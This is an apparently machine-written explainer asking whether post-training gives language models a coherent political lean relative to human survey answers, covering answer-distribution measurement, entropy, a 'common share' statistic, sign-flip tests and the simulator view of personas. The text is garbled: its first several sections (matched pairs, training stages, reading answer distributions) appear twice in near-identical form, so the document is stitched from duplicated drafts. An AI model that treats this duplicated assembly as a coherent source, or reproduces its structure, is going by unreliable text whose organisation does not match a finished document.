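# Do post-trained language models depart from human opinion more coherently than base models?

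## Base models, post-trained models and survey questions

Researchers study the opinions that language models express by giving them the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give to people. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant, like the models behind ChatGPT. A base model and the post-trained model that its developer made from it form a matched pair, which researchers can compare to see how the further training affected the opinions.

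*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses as its worked example a survey question about how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. The table's figures for this question are invented, but the most common human answer is "somewhat likely", as in the paper's example.

| Answer | Survey respondents | Base model | Post-trained model |
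|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Somewhat likely | 45% | 25% | 38% |
| Not very likely | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The respondents' column is the reference distribution, the share of a human population that chose each option. With the answers scored 1 to 4 from top to bottom, the respondents average 2.25, the base model 2.35 and the post-trained model 1.42. A model's deviation on a question is its average minus the respondents' average. Here the deviation is +0.10 for the base model, towards "unlikely", and −0.83 for the post-trained model, towards "likely".

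The hypothesis is about how models deviate from human opinion across hundreds of survey questions, because one question can't establish a pattern. It holds that a base model's deviations are scattered. The model might be slightly too sceptical about discrimination, slightly too far the other way on gun laws, and pulled towards whichever option is labelled A on a third question. The hypothesis also holds that a post-trained model's deviations have a common lean, meaning that they mostly point the same way when all the questions are put on one scale, such as conservative to liberal. A bolder version adds that this lean shows a character has appeared, an assistant with preferences of its own. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

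The first claim is also doubtful. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It measured, among other things, how often a model resembled the same demographic groups from topic to topic. Three of the four base models scored higher on this measure than every post-trained model tested, which is roughly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

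### The two rounds of training

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. Dolma, a published training corpus, holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*).

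Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model with the same next-token objective on requests paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early case, used roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human annotators. Barolo notes that newer systems often use millions, many of them synthetic.

Preference optimisation comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict those rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's preferences between responses, without the second network.

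Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes how OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, went through SFT, DPO and then this kind of reinforcement learning. Its developers released the base model and the version after each stage. Researchers can therefore give the same survey to all four versions, which makes the OLMo family unusually useful for this question.

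None of these stages targets opinions on hiring or guns, but the training data include some political content. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies documents from OLMo 3's training sets, and left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data. More than 97% of the documents in each set fell into neither class, so the ratios alone do not show how much the imbalance affected the model.

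### Reading an answer distribution

The standard way to get an opinion out of a model does not involve letting it write an answer. It goes like this, with figures that lead to the base model's column in the table:

1. The researcher writes out the question as plain text, lists the options under the letters A to E (E being a refusal), and ends the prompt with the word "Answer:".
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose A gets 0.12, B 0.10, C 0.10, D 0.08 and E 0.02. The other 0.58 goes to tokens that are no answer at all, such as a line break or the word "The".
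3. The researcher keeps A to D and divides each by their sum, 0.40. The result is 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, which is the model's answer distribution.

Santurkar and colleagues leave out the refusal because it doesn't fit on a scale from likely to unlikely, and they report it separately. In this example, it is 0.02 out of 0.42, or about 5%.

The last step divides by the total probability on the four answer letters, so the result doesn't show how large that total was. A model that puts 0.99 of its probability on the letters and one that puts 0.40 there can end up with identical distributions. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more for post-trained models. They call that reasonable, and it probably does rule out pure noise, but a base model's percentages may still describe well under half of its next-token probability.

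The prompt ends in "Answer:" because a base model has no chat format and treats an instruction as more text to continue. Barolo shows a small base model doing this, while its post-trained counterpart replies to the request. The researcher therefore has to write a document in which a letter is the natural next thing. A post-trained model has had later training on conversations, usually with special markers between the user's turn and the assistant's. Giving both models in a matched pair the bare document takes the post-trained one out of its usual format, but if each gets the format that suits it, any gap between them may come from the prompts and not from the training. I don't think studies can fully avoid this problem, so they choose one approach or the other.

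## Base models, post-trained models and survey questions

Researchers study the opinions that language models express by giving them the same multiple-choice questions that pollsters give to people. A base model has been trained only to predict text. A post-trained model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a base model that has been trained further to act as an assistant. A base model and the post-trained model its developer made from it form a matched pair, which researchers can compare to study how the further training affected the opinions expressed.

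*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) uses as its worked example a survey question about how likely it is these days that a woman will lose a job or promotion to a man who is no better qualified. The figures in the table are invented, but "somewhat likely" is the most common human answer both there and in the original example.

| Answer | Survey respondents | Base model | Post-trained model |
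|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Somewhat likely | 45% | 25% | 38% |
| Not very likely | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| Very unlikely | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The respondents' column is the reference distribution, which is the share of a human population that chose each option. If the answers are scored 1 to 4 from top to bottom, the respondents average 2.25, the base model 2.35 and the post-trained model 1.42. A model's deviation on a question is the signed difference between its average and the respondents' average. Here the base model deviates by 0.1 towards "unlikely" and the post-trained model by about 0.8 towards "likely".

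The hypothesis is about the pattern of deviations from human opinion across hundreds of questions, so a single question can't test it. It holds that a base model's deviations are scattered. The model might be slightly too sceptical about discrimination, slightly too far the other way on gun laws, and drawn on another question to whichever option is labelled A. A post-trained model's deviations would mostly point the same way once all the questions are placed on one scale, such as conservative to liberal, which makes them a common lean. A stronger version of the hypothesis adds that this lean shows the assistant has a character with preferences of its own, but the lean could exist without such a character.

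The lean itself is also uncertain. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, included a measure of how often a model resembled the same demographic groups from topic to topic. Three of the four base models scored higher on this measure than every post-trained model tested, which is roughly the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

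### The two rounds of training

In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), the published training corpus Dolma holds three trillion tokens, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages.

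Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on requests paired with good responses. An early example, InstructGPT, was trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators. Newer systems are often trained on millions of examples, some of them synthetic.

Preference optimisation comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Training then shifts the language model towards responses that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on these comparisons, without a second network.

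Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics or code. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes how OLMo-2-7B, a fully open model, went through SFT, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning. The base model and the version from each later stage can all be downloaded, so the OLMo family is unusually useful here because a researcher can give the same survey to all four versions.

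None of these stages is meant to shape opinions on hiring or guns, but the data include some political content. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classifies documents from OLMo 3's training sets and finds that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data. More than 97% of the documents in each set were classified as neither, so the ratios alone do not establish how much this imbalance affected the model.

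### Reading an answer distribution

The usual way to get an opinion out of a model does not involve letting it write an answer. It goes like this, with figures that lead to the base model's column in the table:

1. The researcher writes out the question as plain text, lists the options under the letters A to E (E being a refusal), and ends the prompt with the word "Answer:".
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Suppose A gets 0.12, B 0.10, C 0.10, D 0.08 and E 0.02. The other 0.58 goes to tokens that are no answer at all, such as a line break or the word "The".
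3. The researcher keeps A to D and divides each by their sum, 0.40. The result is 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, which is the model's answer distribution.

Santurkar and colleagues leave out the refusal because it doesn't fall on a scale from likely to unlikely. They report it separately, and in this example its share would be 0.02 out of 0.42, or about 5%.

The division in the last step hides how much probability the model put on the answer letters. A model that puts 0.99 of its probability on the four letters can end up with the same distribution as one that puts 0.40 there. In the same study, the answer letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more for the post-trained models. That is probably enough to rule out pure noise, but a base model's percentages may describe well under half of what it would have written next.

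The prompt ends in "Answer:" so that a letter is the natural next thing for a base model to write. A base model has no chat format and treats an instruction as more text to continue. Barolo shows a small base model doing this, while the post-trained version replies to the request. A post-trained model is later trained on conversations, usually with special markers between the user's turn and the assistant's. Giving both models in a matched pair the bare document therefore puts the post-trained one outside its usual format. But if each model gets the format that suits it, a gap between them may come from the prompts and not from the training.

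Some studies also use different methods to read the answers of base and post-trained models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the answers of human groups, uses next-letter probabilities for base models but written-out percentages for post-trained models. This is reasonable, since the post-trained models did consistently better that way, but the choice of method can change the results a great deal. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), GPT-4o answered 100 American survey questions in two ways. When it answered as one described respondent after another, the pooled answers were 0.46 from the human distribution, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. When it estimated the percentages directly, the distance was 0.22. A difference this large between methods could easily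 obscure a difference between two models.

The base model in a comparison may not be the one the post-trained model was built from. OpenAI's post-trained text-davinci-002 was built from code-davinci-002, but readers often compare it and text-davinci-003 with the base model davinci.

### Spread and direction

Researchers measure how spread out an answer distribution is by its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the options. With two options, a 50/50 split has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, a 99/1 split has 0.08, and a 100/0 split has 0. Dividing by the maximum for the number of options gives normalized entropy, which makes questions with different numbers of options comparable. The entropy of human answers varies a lot from question to question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of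 Large Language Models*, give two examples from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey. The question about the respondent's sex divides people almost evenly, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past twelve months.

In the invented example, the respondents' answers have an entropy of 1.81 bits out of a possible 2, the base model's 1.99 and the post-trained model's 1.09. The drop from the base model to the post-trained model is called narrowing, which means that probability has become concentrated on fewer answers. Narrowing doesn't establish a lean, because entropy doesn't measure direction. A 90/10 split and a 10/90 split both have 0.47 bits. If post-training moved most of a model's probability to liberal answers on half the questions and to conservative answers on the other half, the model would narrow a great deal without acquiring a common lean.

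The bolder version of the hypothesis involves an assistant persona, the character that a post-trained model supposedly enacts when it answers users, with its own traits and preferences. Survey researchers also use "persona" to mean a description of a respondent that they put into the prompt so that the model will answer as that person.

### What a text predictor ought to answer

A base model should arguably match the people who wrote its training text. Suppose that at some point in a text, 70% of writers continue with A and 30% with B. A model that gives A the probability q incurs an average penalty of −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q) bits. The penalty is smallest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.7. The penalty there is 0.88 bits, compared with 2.00 for a model that gives A a probability of 0.99. So pretraining favors models that reproduce the minority's share over models that are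 too confident in the majority answer. Hu and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which rewards the best-scoring response and gives the model little reason to keep assigning probability to the others.

The people who wrote a base model's training text are not a representative sample of the public. Pew Research Center, whose polls supply many of the reference distributions, recruits its panel from a random sample of US addresses, reaches households without internet access by phone or by giving them tablets, and weights the answers to correct for nonresponse. No one samples or weights web text this way. A person who posts daily counts for far more than one who never posts, and, as Suh and colleagues note, pretraining data over-represent some populations and under-represent others. The text also comes from many countries and years, whereas the polls that Santurkar and colleagues used cover Americans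 between 2017 and 2021. A base model could therefore predict its text perfectly and still deviate from the poll. Its deviations might even lean consistently toward the views of prolific writers, which would count against the claim that base models deviate in scattered ways.

The survey prompt also doesn't describe who is answering. A perfect predictor would therefore have to average over everyone who might plausibly have written the next letter, and on the web a page with lettered options and the word "Answer:" is more likely to be a quiz than a poll. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), which used six questionnaire items with five options each, simulated answers had a mean entropy of 1.24 bits when the prompt described no respondent, compared with 2.20 bits for real people, and 60% of the simulated answers were at the midpoint. Conditioning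 the simulated respondents on one other questionnaire raised the mean entropy to 2.01 bits.

The behavior of base models in practice fits the argument poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found their base models closest to lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, and suggested that the models "mimic similar pools of human writers". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have a more mundane explanation. When the order of the options is randomized, base models give nearly even answers to almost any question, and these groups' answers happen to be the closest to an even split.

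There are three competing explanations for any lean that post-trained models show. On the persona view, a pretrained model can continue text as many different characters, and post-training selects one of them, whose preferences then appear across unrelated questions. On the inheritance view, the lean comes from the pretraining text, so the base model already has it and post-training at most makes it easier to see. On the narrowing view, post-training concentrates probability on fewer answers, which can look like a character's opinions without any character behind them. The measurement objection to all three is that much of the pattern comes from how researchers ask the questions and read off the answers.

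## How to tell a common lean from scattered error

Two models can be equally far from public opinion on average even if one errs in every direction and the other nearly always errs towards the liberal answer. The difference is easiest to see on questions with two options, where a deviation is the model's probability for the liberal option minus the share of people who chose it. In the invented figures below, a positive deviation means the model is more liberal than the public.

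| Question | Respondents | Base model | Deviation | Post-trained model | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.70 | +0.25 |

The squared deviations average 0.032 for the base model and 0.041 for the post-trained model. The square roots of these averages, 0.18 and 0.20, give the size of a typical deviation, so the two models fit public opinion about equally badly. But the base model's deviations average zero, while the post-trained model's average +0.16.

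For any set of deviations d,

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

The squared mean is the part of the misfit that a single uniform shift would remove. If every answer from the post-trained model moved 0.16 towards the conservative option, only the variance, the scatter around the average, would remain. The common share is the squared mean divided by the total misfit. It is 0 for the base model and 0.0256/0.041, or about 0.62, for the post-trained model.

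The common share depends on which answer counts as liberal, so researchers have to decide that before they look at any model's answers. If someone went through the base model's column afterwards and labelled whichever option it over-chose as the liberal one, all four deviations of 0.20 would become positive, and the share would rise from 0 to 0.80.

Even honest labelling takes some judgement. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, had two people label 89 political statements by whether agreeing with them was left-wing or right-wing. Their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some questions have no obvious side. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, scored partisan lean only on four highly polarised topics, including abortion and immigration, and assessed five others,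 such as foreign policy and misinformation, differently. Their partisan score combines the direction of a model's lean with its consistency. A combined score is convenient for ranking 43 models, but a low score could come from either a weak lean or an erratic one.

### How much lean chance can produce

Random errors rarely cancel exactly, so even a model with no lean will usually have a common share above zero. Squaring the sum of the deviations on n questions gives the sum of their squares plus a cross-term for every pair. If the deviations are independent and average zero, the cross-terms also average zero. The squared mean is then, on average, the sum of squares divided by n², which is 1/n of the mean squared deviation. With five questions, chance alone gives an expected share of about 0.20.

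The post-trained model's 0.62 is well above that, but a sign-flip test shows how little five questions can establish. If the errors had no common direction, each would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore keeps the five sizes (0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25), tries all 32 combinations of signs, and counts how many give a sum at least as far from zero as the actual one, 0.80. Only four do:

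- the actual pattern
- the pattern with all five signs positive
- the mirror images of those two

So p = 4/32 = 0.125. Even if all five deviations pointed the same way, p would be 2/32 = 0.0625, which means no result on five questions can pass the usual threshold of 0.05.

On a large questionnaire, even a small common share can be statistically significant, because the strength of the evidence grows roughly with √(n × common share). On 100 questions, a share of only 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.025, even though 95% of the misfit is scatter. A study should therefore report the share as well as the p-value.

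The number of questions can also overstate the number of independent tests. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 46 questions from a large US election survey, covering eight issue areas. If errors were independent from question to question, the expected share would be 1/46, or about 0.02. But a model that is off on one gun question is probably off on the next. If all the errors within an issue moved together, the expected share would be closer to 1/8, or 0.125, so it is safer to flip the signs of all the questions in an issue together.

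A study in psychometrics, the measurement of traits with questionnaires, shows why a null comparison matters. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer as employees from a real Lithuanian workplace survey. They compared the factor structure of the models' answers, meaning which items rise and fall together, with that of the human answers. Their similarity index, Tucker's φ, equals 1 when the two structures match, but it is also high whenever all the items relate positively to one factor. They therefore recalculated it after shuffling the items. On a work-engagement questionnaire, 10 of the 37 models scored within the range that shuffled items produced.

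Neither shuffling nor sign-flipping protects against response style, a habit of answering in a certain way whatever the content. The most important response style here is a tendency to agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises tests by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a personality questionnaire to three models and found an agree bias of up to 1.5 scale points, with the models endorsing both statements and their opposites. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how strongly a questionnaire's items correlate with one another, could still look acceptable when the factor structure found in people was missing.

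A bias toward agreeing can look like a political lean. Suppose a model has no political lean but adds 0.15 to "agree" on every question, and agreeing is the liberal answer on 32 questions out of 40. Its deviations toward the liberal answer are +0.15 on 32 questions and −0.15 on 8, so they average +0.09 and the common share is 0.36. The sign-flip test would give a p-value below 0.001. If agreeing were the liberal answer on exactly half the questions, the share would be zero.

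Faulborn and colleagues built this kind of balance into their measure. They calculate how much more often a model agrees than disagrees with left-wing statements, do the same for right-wing statements, and take half the difference. A model that agrees with everything gets the maximum on both sides, so its total is zero. Balanced statements don't correct for every response style, though. A responder that splits evenly on every question will seem to lean against the public's majority view on each one.

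### Noise, stable quirks and a lean

A common share near zero is ambiguous. The base model's +0.20 on question 1 could be an accident of phrasing, or it could appear every time someone asks about that subject. These cases differ in wording stability, the degree to which deviations recur when a researcher rewords the question or reorders its options.

A researcher can treat each deviation as the sum of a lean common to all questions, a quirk specific to the question that recurs under every wording, and a remainder specific to one wording. To separate them, the researcher asks every question in two wordings and multiplies the two deviations. If the deviations contain only the remainder, the products are negative as often as positive and average to zero. Deviations that recur under both wordings give positive products. The table shows this with the earlier figures and an invented second wording.

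| Case | First wording | Second wording | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20, 0.00 | −0.20, −0.20, +0.20, +0.20, 0.00 | 0 |
| Stable but idiosyncratic profile | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.20, +0.20, −0.20, 0.00 | 0.032 |
| Common lean | +0.30, +0.10, +0.20, −0.05, +0.25 | +0.25, +0.15, +0.20, 0.00, +0.20 | 0.036 |

The top two rows have the same first column and a common share of zero, even though one model shows no sign of an opinion and the other shows four firm ones. In the bottom row, the misfit averages 0.037 over the two wordings. The lean accounts for 0.0256 of that (69%), stable quirks for 0.0104 (28%) and wording for the remaining 3%.

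The political scientists Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan split people's opinions in a similar way in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*. They analysed a survey that put 13 policy questions to 1,137 Americans in January 2014 and again to 513 of them in late February. They counted a view as ideological if the person's other answers predicted it, as idiosyncratic if they didn't but the person still held it the second time, and as unstable if it had changed. On average, ideology accounted for 14% of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42% and instability for 45%. On the questions that both state legislators and the public answered, ideology accounted for 55% of the variation among legislators and 15% among the public.

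Most of people's stable opinions don't line up on a left-right scale, so a model whose deviations don't line up either isn't necessarily broken. Lauderdale and colleagues also found that one round of the survey gave nearly the same figure for ideology but could not separate idiosyncrasy from instability. Similarly, a study that gives a model each question only once might detect a lean, but it can't establish whether the remaining deviations are noise.

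Faulborn and colleagues tested the effect of wording much more thoroughly. They wrote each of their 89 statements in three forms (the original, a paraphrase and a version that reversed its politics), put ten different prefixes before each form, and tested 11 models on all 30 variants. The four base models had overall scores around zero, and whether they leaned left or right depended on the prefix. One Llama 2 base model scored as moderately left-wing when the prefix asked for its opinion on the statement and strongly right-wing when the prefix was "Please respond to the provided statement." The post-trained models mostly stayed on the left across prefixes.

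The base models' overall direction therefore seems to come from the wording. But an average over 89 statements could hide consistent biases on individual ones, and the scores measure distance from a neutral zero, not from human answers. The base models' estimates were also less certain because their answers were poorer.

Repeating a question in exactly the same words is a much weaker check than asking it in alternate forms. Repetition measures the randomness in how the model picks its words, which nearly disappears at the lowest sampling setting. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study that gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with the options shuffled. Only six answered with acceptable reliability.

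### Coherence within a model and agreement between models

A "shared" lean could mean that one model's deviations point the same way across questions, or that different models deviate in the same way on the same questions. Neither implies the other. If ten models all had the base model's deviations from the first table, they would agree perfectly, but each would have a common share of zero. If five models leaned strongly liberal and five strongly conservative, each would be coherent, but the ten would have no lean in common.

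The hypothesis about scatter and lean is mainly about coherence within a single model. Showing that post-training gives every developer's model the same assistant character would also require evidence that the models agree with each other.

Two models' deviations from human opinion can correlate across questions simply because both are measured from the same human figures. If the models' answers are unrelated to each other and to the public's, and all three vary equally from question to question, the deviations will still correlate at 0.5. Agreement between models should therefore be compared with the correlation that remains after shuffling each model's answers across the questions and then subtracting the human figures.

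*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, distinguishes studies that treat a model as an individual from those that treat it as a population. A model treated as an individual is reliable if it gives the same answers on alternate forms of a test and when the options are reordered. Cronbach's alpha requires differences between respondents, so researchers have to create them by varying the prompt or pooling models. A high alpha across 40 models can therefore reflect differences between the models, and is not evidence that any one of them is coherent.

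Models can also share a profile and still differ consistently from one another. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine post-trained models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The average answers across the nine models were above the midpoint of the scale on traits such as openness, conscientiousness and fairness, and below it on dominance and harmful intent. Yet the models differed from one another on 19 of 20 dimensions. One model's answers varied much less between runs than answers varied between models, and they were similar enough to identify the model.

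The individual profiles didn't simply follow the developer either, since two Claude models were the closest pair in the study but two Gemini models were clearly apart. Shao and colleagues plausibly attribute the common profile to alignment training, but they tested no base models, so they could not show that training produced it. A lean away from the midpoint of a scale also doesn't establish a departure from human opinion, because most people would place themselves on the pleasant side of a question about harmful intent too.

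### Characters without a constant sign

The common share can miss steady views that lean in different directions on different issues. A person can be consistently liberal on healthcare and consistently conservative on policing. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on British panel surveys, argues that such combinations are widespread and affect how people vote. An assistant persona could have a similar mix of views, and its deviations would then partly cancel out.

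Aldahoul and colleagues find these mixtures in language models. They told each model to answer as a US voter and placed it on a separate scale for each of eight issues, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Subtracting the median voter's position from the model's on each issue gives eight deviations per model. Negative values now mean that the model is more liberal than the median voter. The table gives the common share and the sign-flip test result for three of the models.

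| Model | Mean deviation | Common share | Sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.52 | 0.88 | 0.008 |
| Mistral Large | −0.34 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | +0.04 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o is to the left of the median voter on all eight issues. Mistral Large is to the left on seven, but its score on policing is 0.84, close to the average strong Republican's. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's common share is almost zero, even though several of its deviations are large. It is well to the right of the median voter on gun control (1.05 against 0.33) and well to the left on healthcare (−0.21 against 0.39).

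The result depends on how the issues are weighted. On a single scale built from all 46 questions, Aldahoul and colleagues place Claude 4.6 Sonnet on the Democratic side, like every other model they tested. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), reports a more extreme version of the pattern, with a strong bias on each topic that varied randomly between topics.

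Aldahoul and colleagues also measured consistency across the 46 questions. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and took the variance. Since the square of either number is 1, the variance is 1 minus the squared mean, and the squared mean is the common share measured from a neutral zero. The median voter's variance was about 0.79, which gives a common share of about 0.21. Strong partisans had an average variance of 0.61 and the language models 0.60, so their shares were 0.39 and 0.40. A model with a share of 0.40 would be on the same side for about 82% of the questions.

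They then applied this measure to three matched pairs, from the Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which made them at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the result is exploratory, covers three families, and measures distance from neutral rather than from the public. A model that gave the majority's answer to every question could get a sizeable share on this measure if most of those majorities were on the same side.

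The order of the options doesn't fully explain the base models' inconsistency, because over 85% of their most frequent answers stayed the same when the order changed. The researchers dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the option listed first.

Researchers can use principal component analysis to detect a profile of mixed sign. It starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per question, and finds the weights on the questions that best capture how the rows differ. The weights can be positive for healthcare and negative for policing. Among the voters in the election survey, the first component explained 32% of the variation in answers.

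The method normally begins by subtracting each column's average, which removes whatever all the respondents have in common. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance between them. A lean that all 50 models shared equally would not appear in that figure, because subtracting the averages would have removed it. Putting base models and their post-trained versions in the same table makes a shared change detectable, because a change that post-training makes in every pair is then a difference between rows.

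A large component may measure something other than the trait the questionnaire names. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the large component in their study partly reflected how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable the answers were. Two models could therefore get different empathy scores because one more readily claims to have an inner life.

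Predicting deviations that the analysis hasn't yet used is a more direct test of coherence. Suppose a model answers two questions on each of four topics, with these deviations:

| Topic | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Guns | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Taxes | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Policing | −0.20 | −0.25 |

The eight deviations average zero, so the common share is zero. But predicting that the second question on each topic will deviate by the same amount as the first gives a mean squared error of only 0.0025. Predicting no deviation gives 0.041, as does predicting a uniform lean from the first question on each topic, because those four deviations average zero. Knowing the topic therefore removes about 94% of the error, so there is a profile even though there is no lean. If the two questions on a topic were connected only by their wording, the prediction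 would fail once the researcher reversed half of the statements.

Predicting across topics is harder because it takes some knowledge of which opinions go together. Researchers can estimate that from human respondents, place the model using its answers on half the topics, and predict its answers on the rest. Failed predictions would be hard to interpret, because a model could have a stable profile that no human group shares. Successful ones could also be misleading. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models playing survey respondents produced statistically significant links on four of seven indirect paths between attitudes and behavior for which the real respondents showed none. The models' answers apparently fit together better than people's do.

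### What a common lean would not prove

A lean that passes all these tests could still come from the pretraining text, or be a side effect of further training that had nothing to do with opinions. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four post-trained models on eight datasets, half political and half neutral. Scores on the test's social axis shifted significantly in at least three of the four task types for every model, and neutral text shifted them about as often as political text did. A change in a model's score after training is therefore weak evidence that the training gave it a political view, let alone a character.

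A persona should affect more than questionnaire answers, but the evidence that it does is poor so far. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave personality questionnaires to six matched pairs of base and post-trained models. The post-trained models' answers varied less, by 40 to 45% according to the main text and 60 to 66% according to a figure caption. Their traits were also more strongly related to one another, mostly in the same directions as in people. These questionnaire results alone look very much like a personality forming.

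Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that measured behavior, such as a card game for risk-taking and a test of whether the model changes its answer when a user disagrees. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model did better than chance, so traits and behavior may match more closely in some large models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about themselves with their choices in described situations. It also found an inconsistent relationship, with higher ratings on several traits going with less of the corresponding behavior.

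## The view that post-training selects an assistant character

Web text comes from millions of people who disagree with one another, so a base model predicts how a page continues more accurately if it can infer what sort of person is writing. A good base model can therefore continue a sermon, a physics lecture or an angry forum post, each in the right manner. Proponents of this view think post-training selects one character from the many a base model can imitate, a helpful AI assistant, and has it answer users.

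### Simulated authors

The pseudonymous writer janus gave the idea its best-known form in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). Earlier writers had sorted possible AIs into agents, which pursue a goal on their own, genies, which follow orders, and oracles, which answer questions. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, janus argued that language models like GPT are none of these. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals, and the characters in its text to creatures that obey those laws and may have goals. Similarly, a base model can write as an ardent socialist given one prompt and an ardent libertarian given another without being either.

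Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a small version of this. He imagined an encyclopedia in which every article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels.

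Of the articles that the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with the first group of authors, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first group, it produced that group's propositions 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs about the toy world, but about two thirds of its articles expressed consistent beliefs. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on such a corpus to have its own belief about any proposition, and that the beliefs belong to the authors it simulates.

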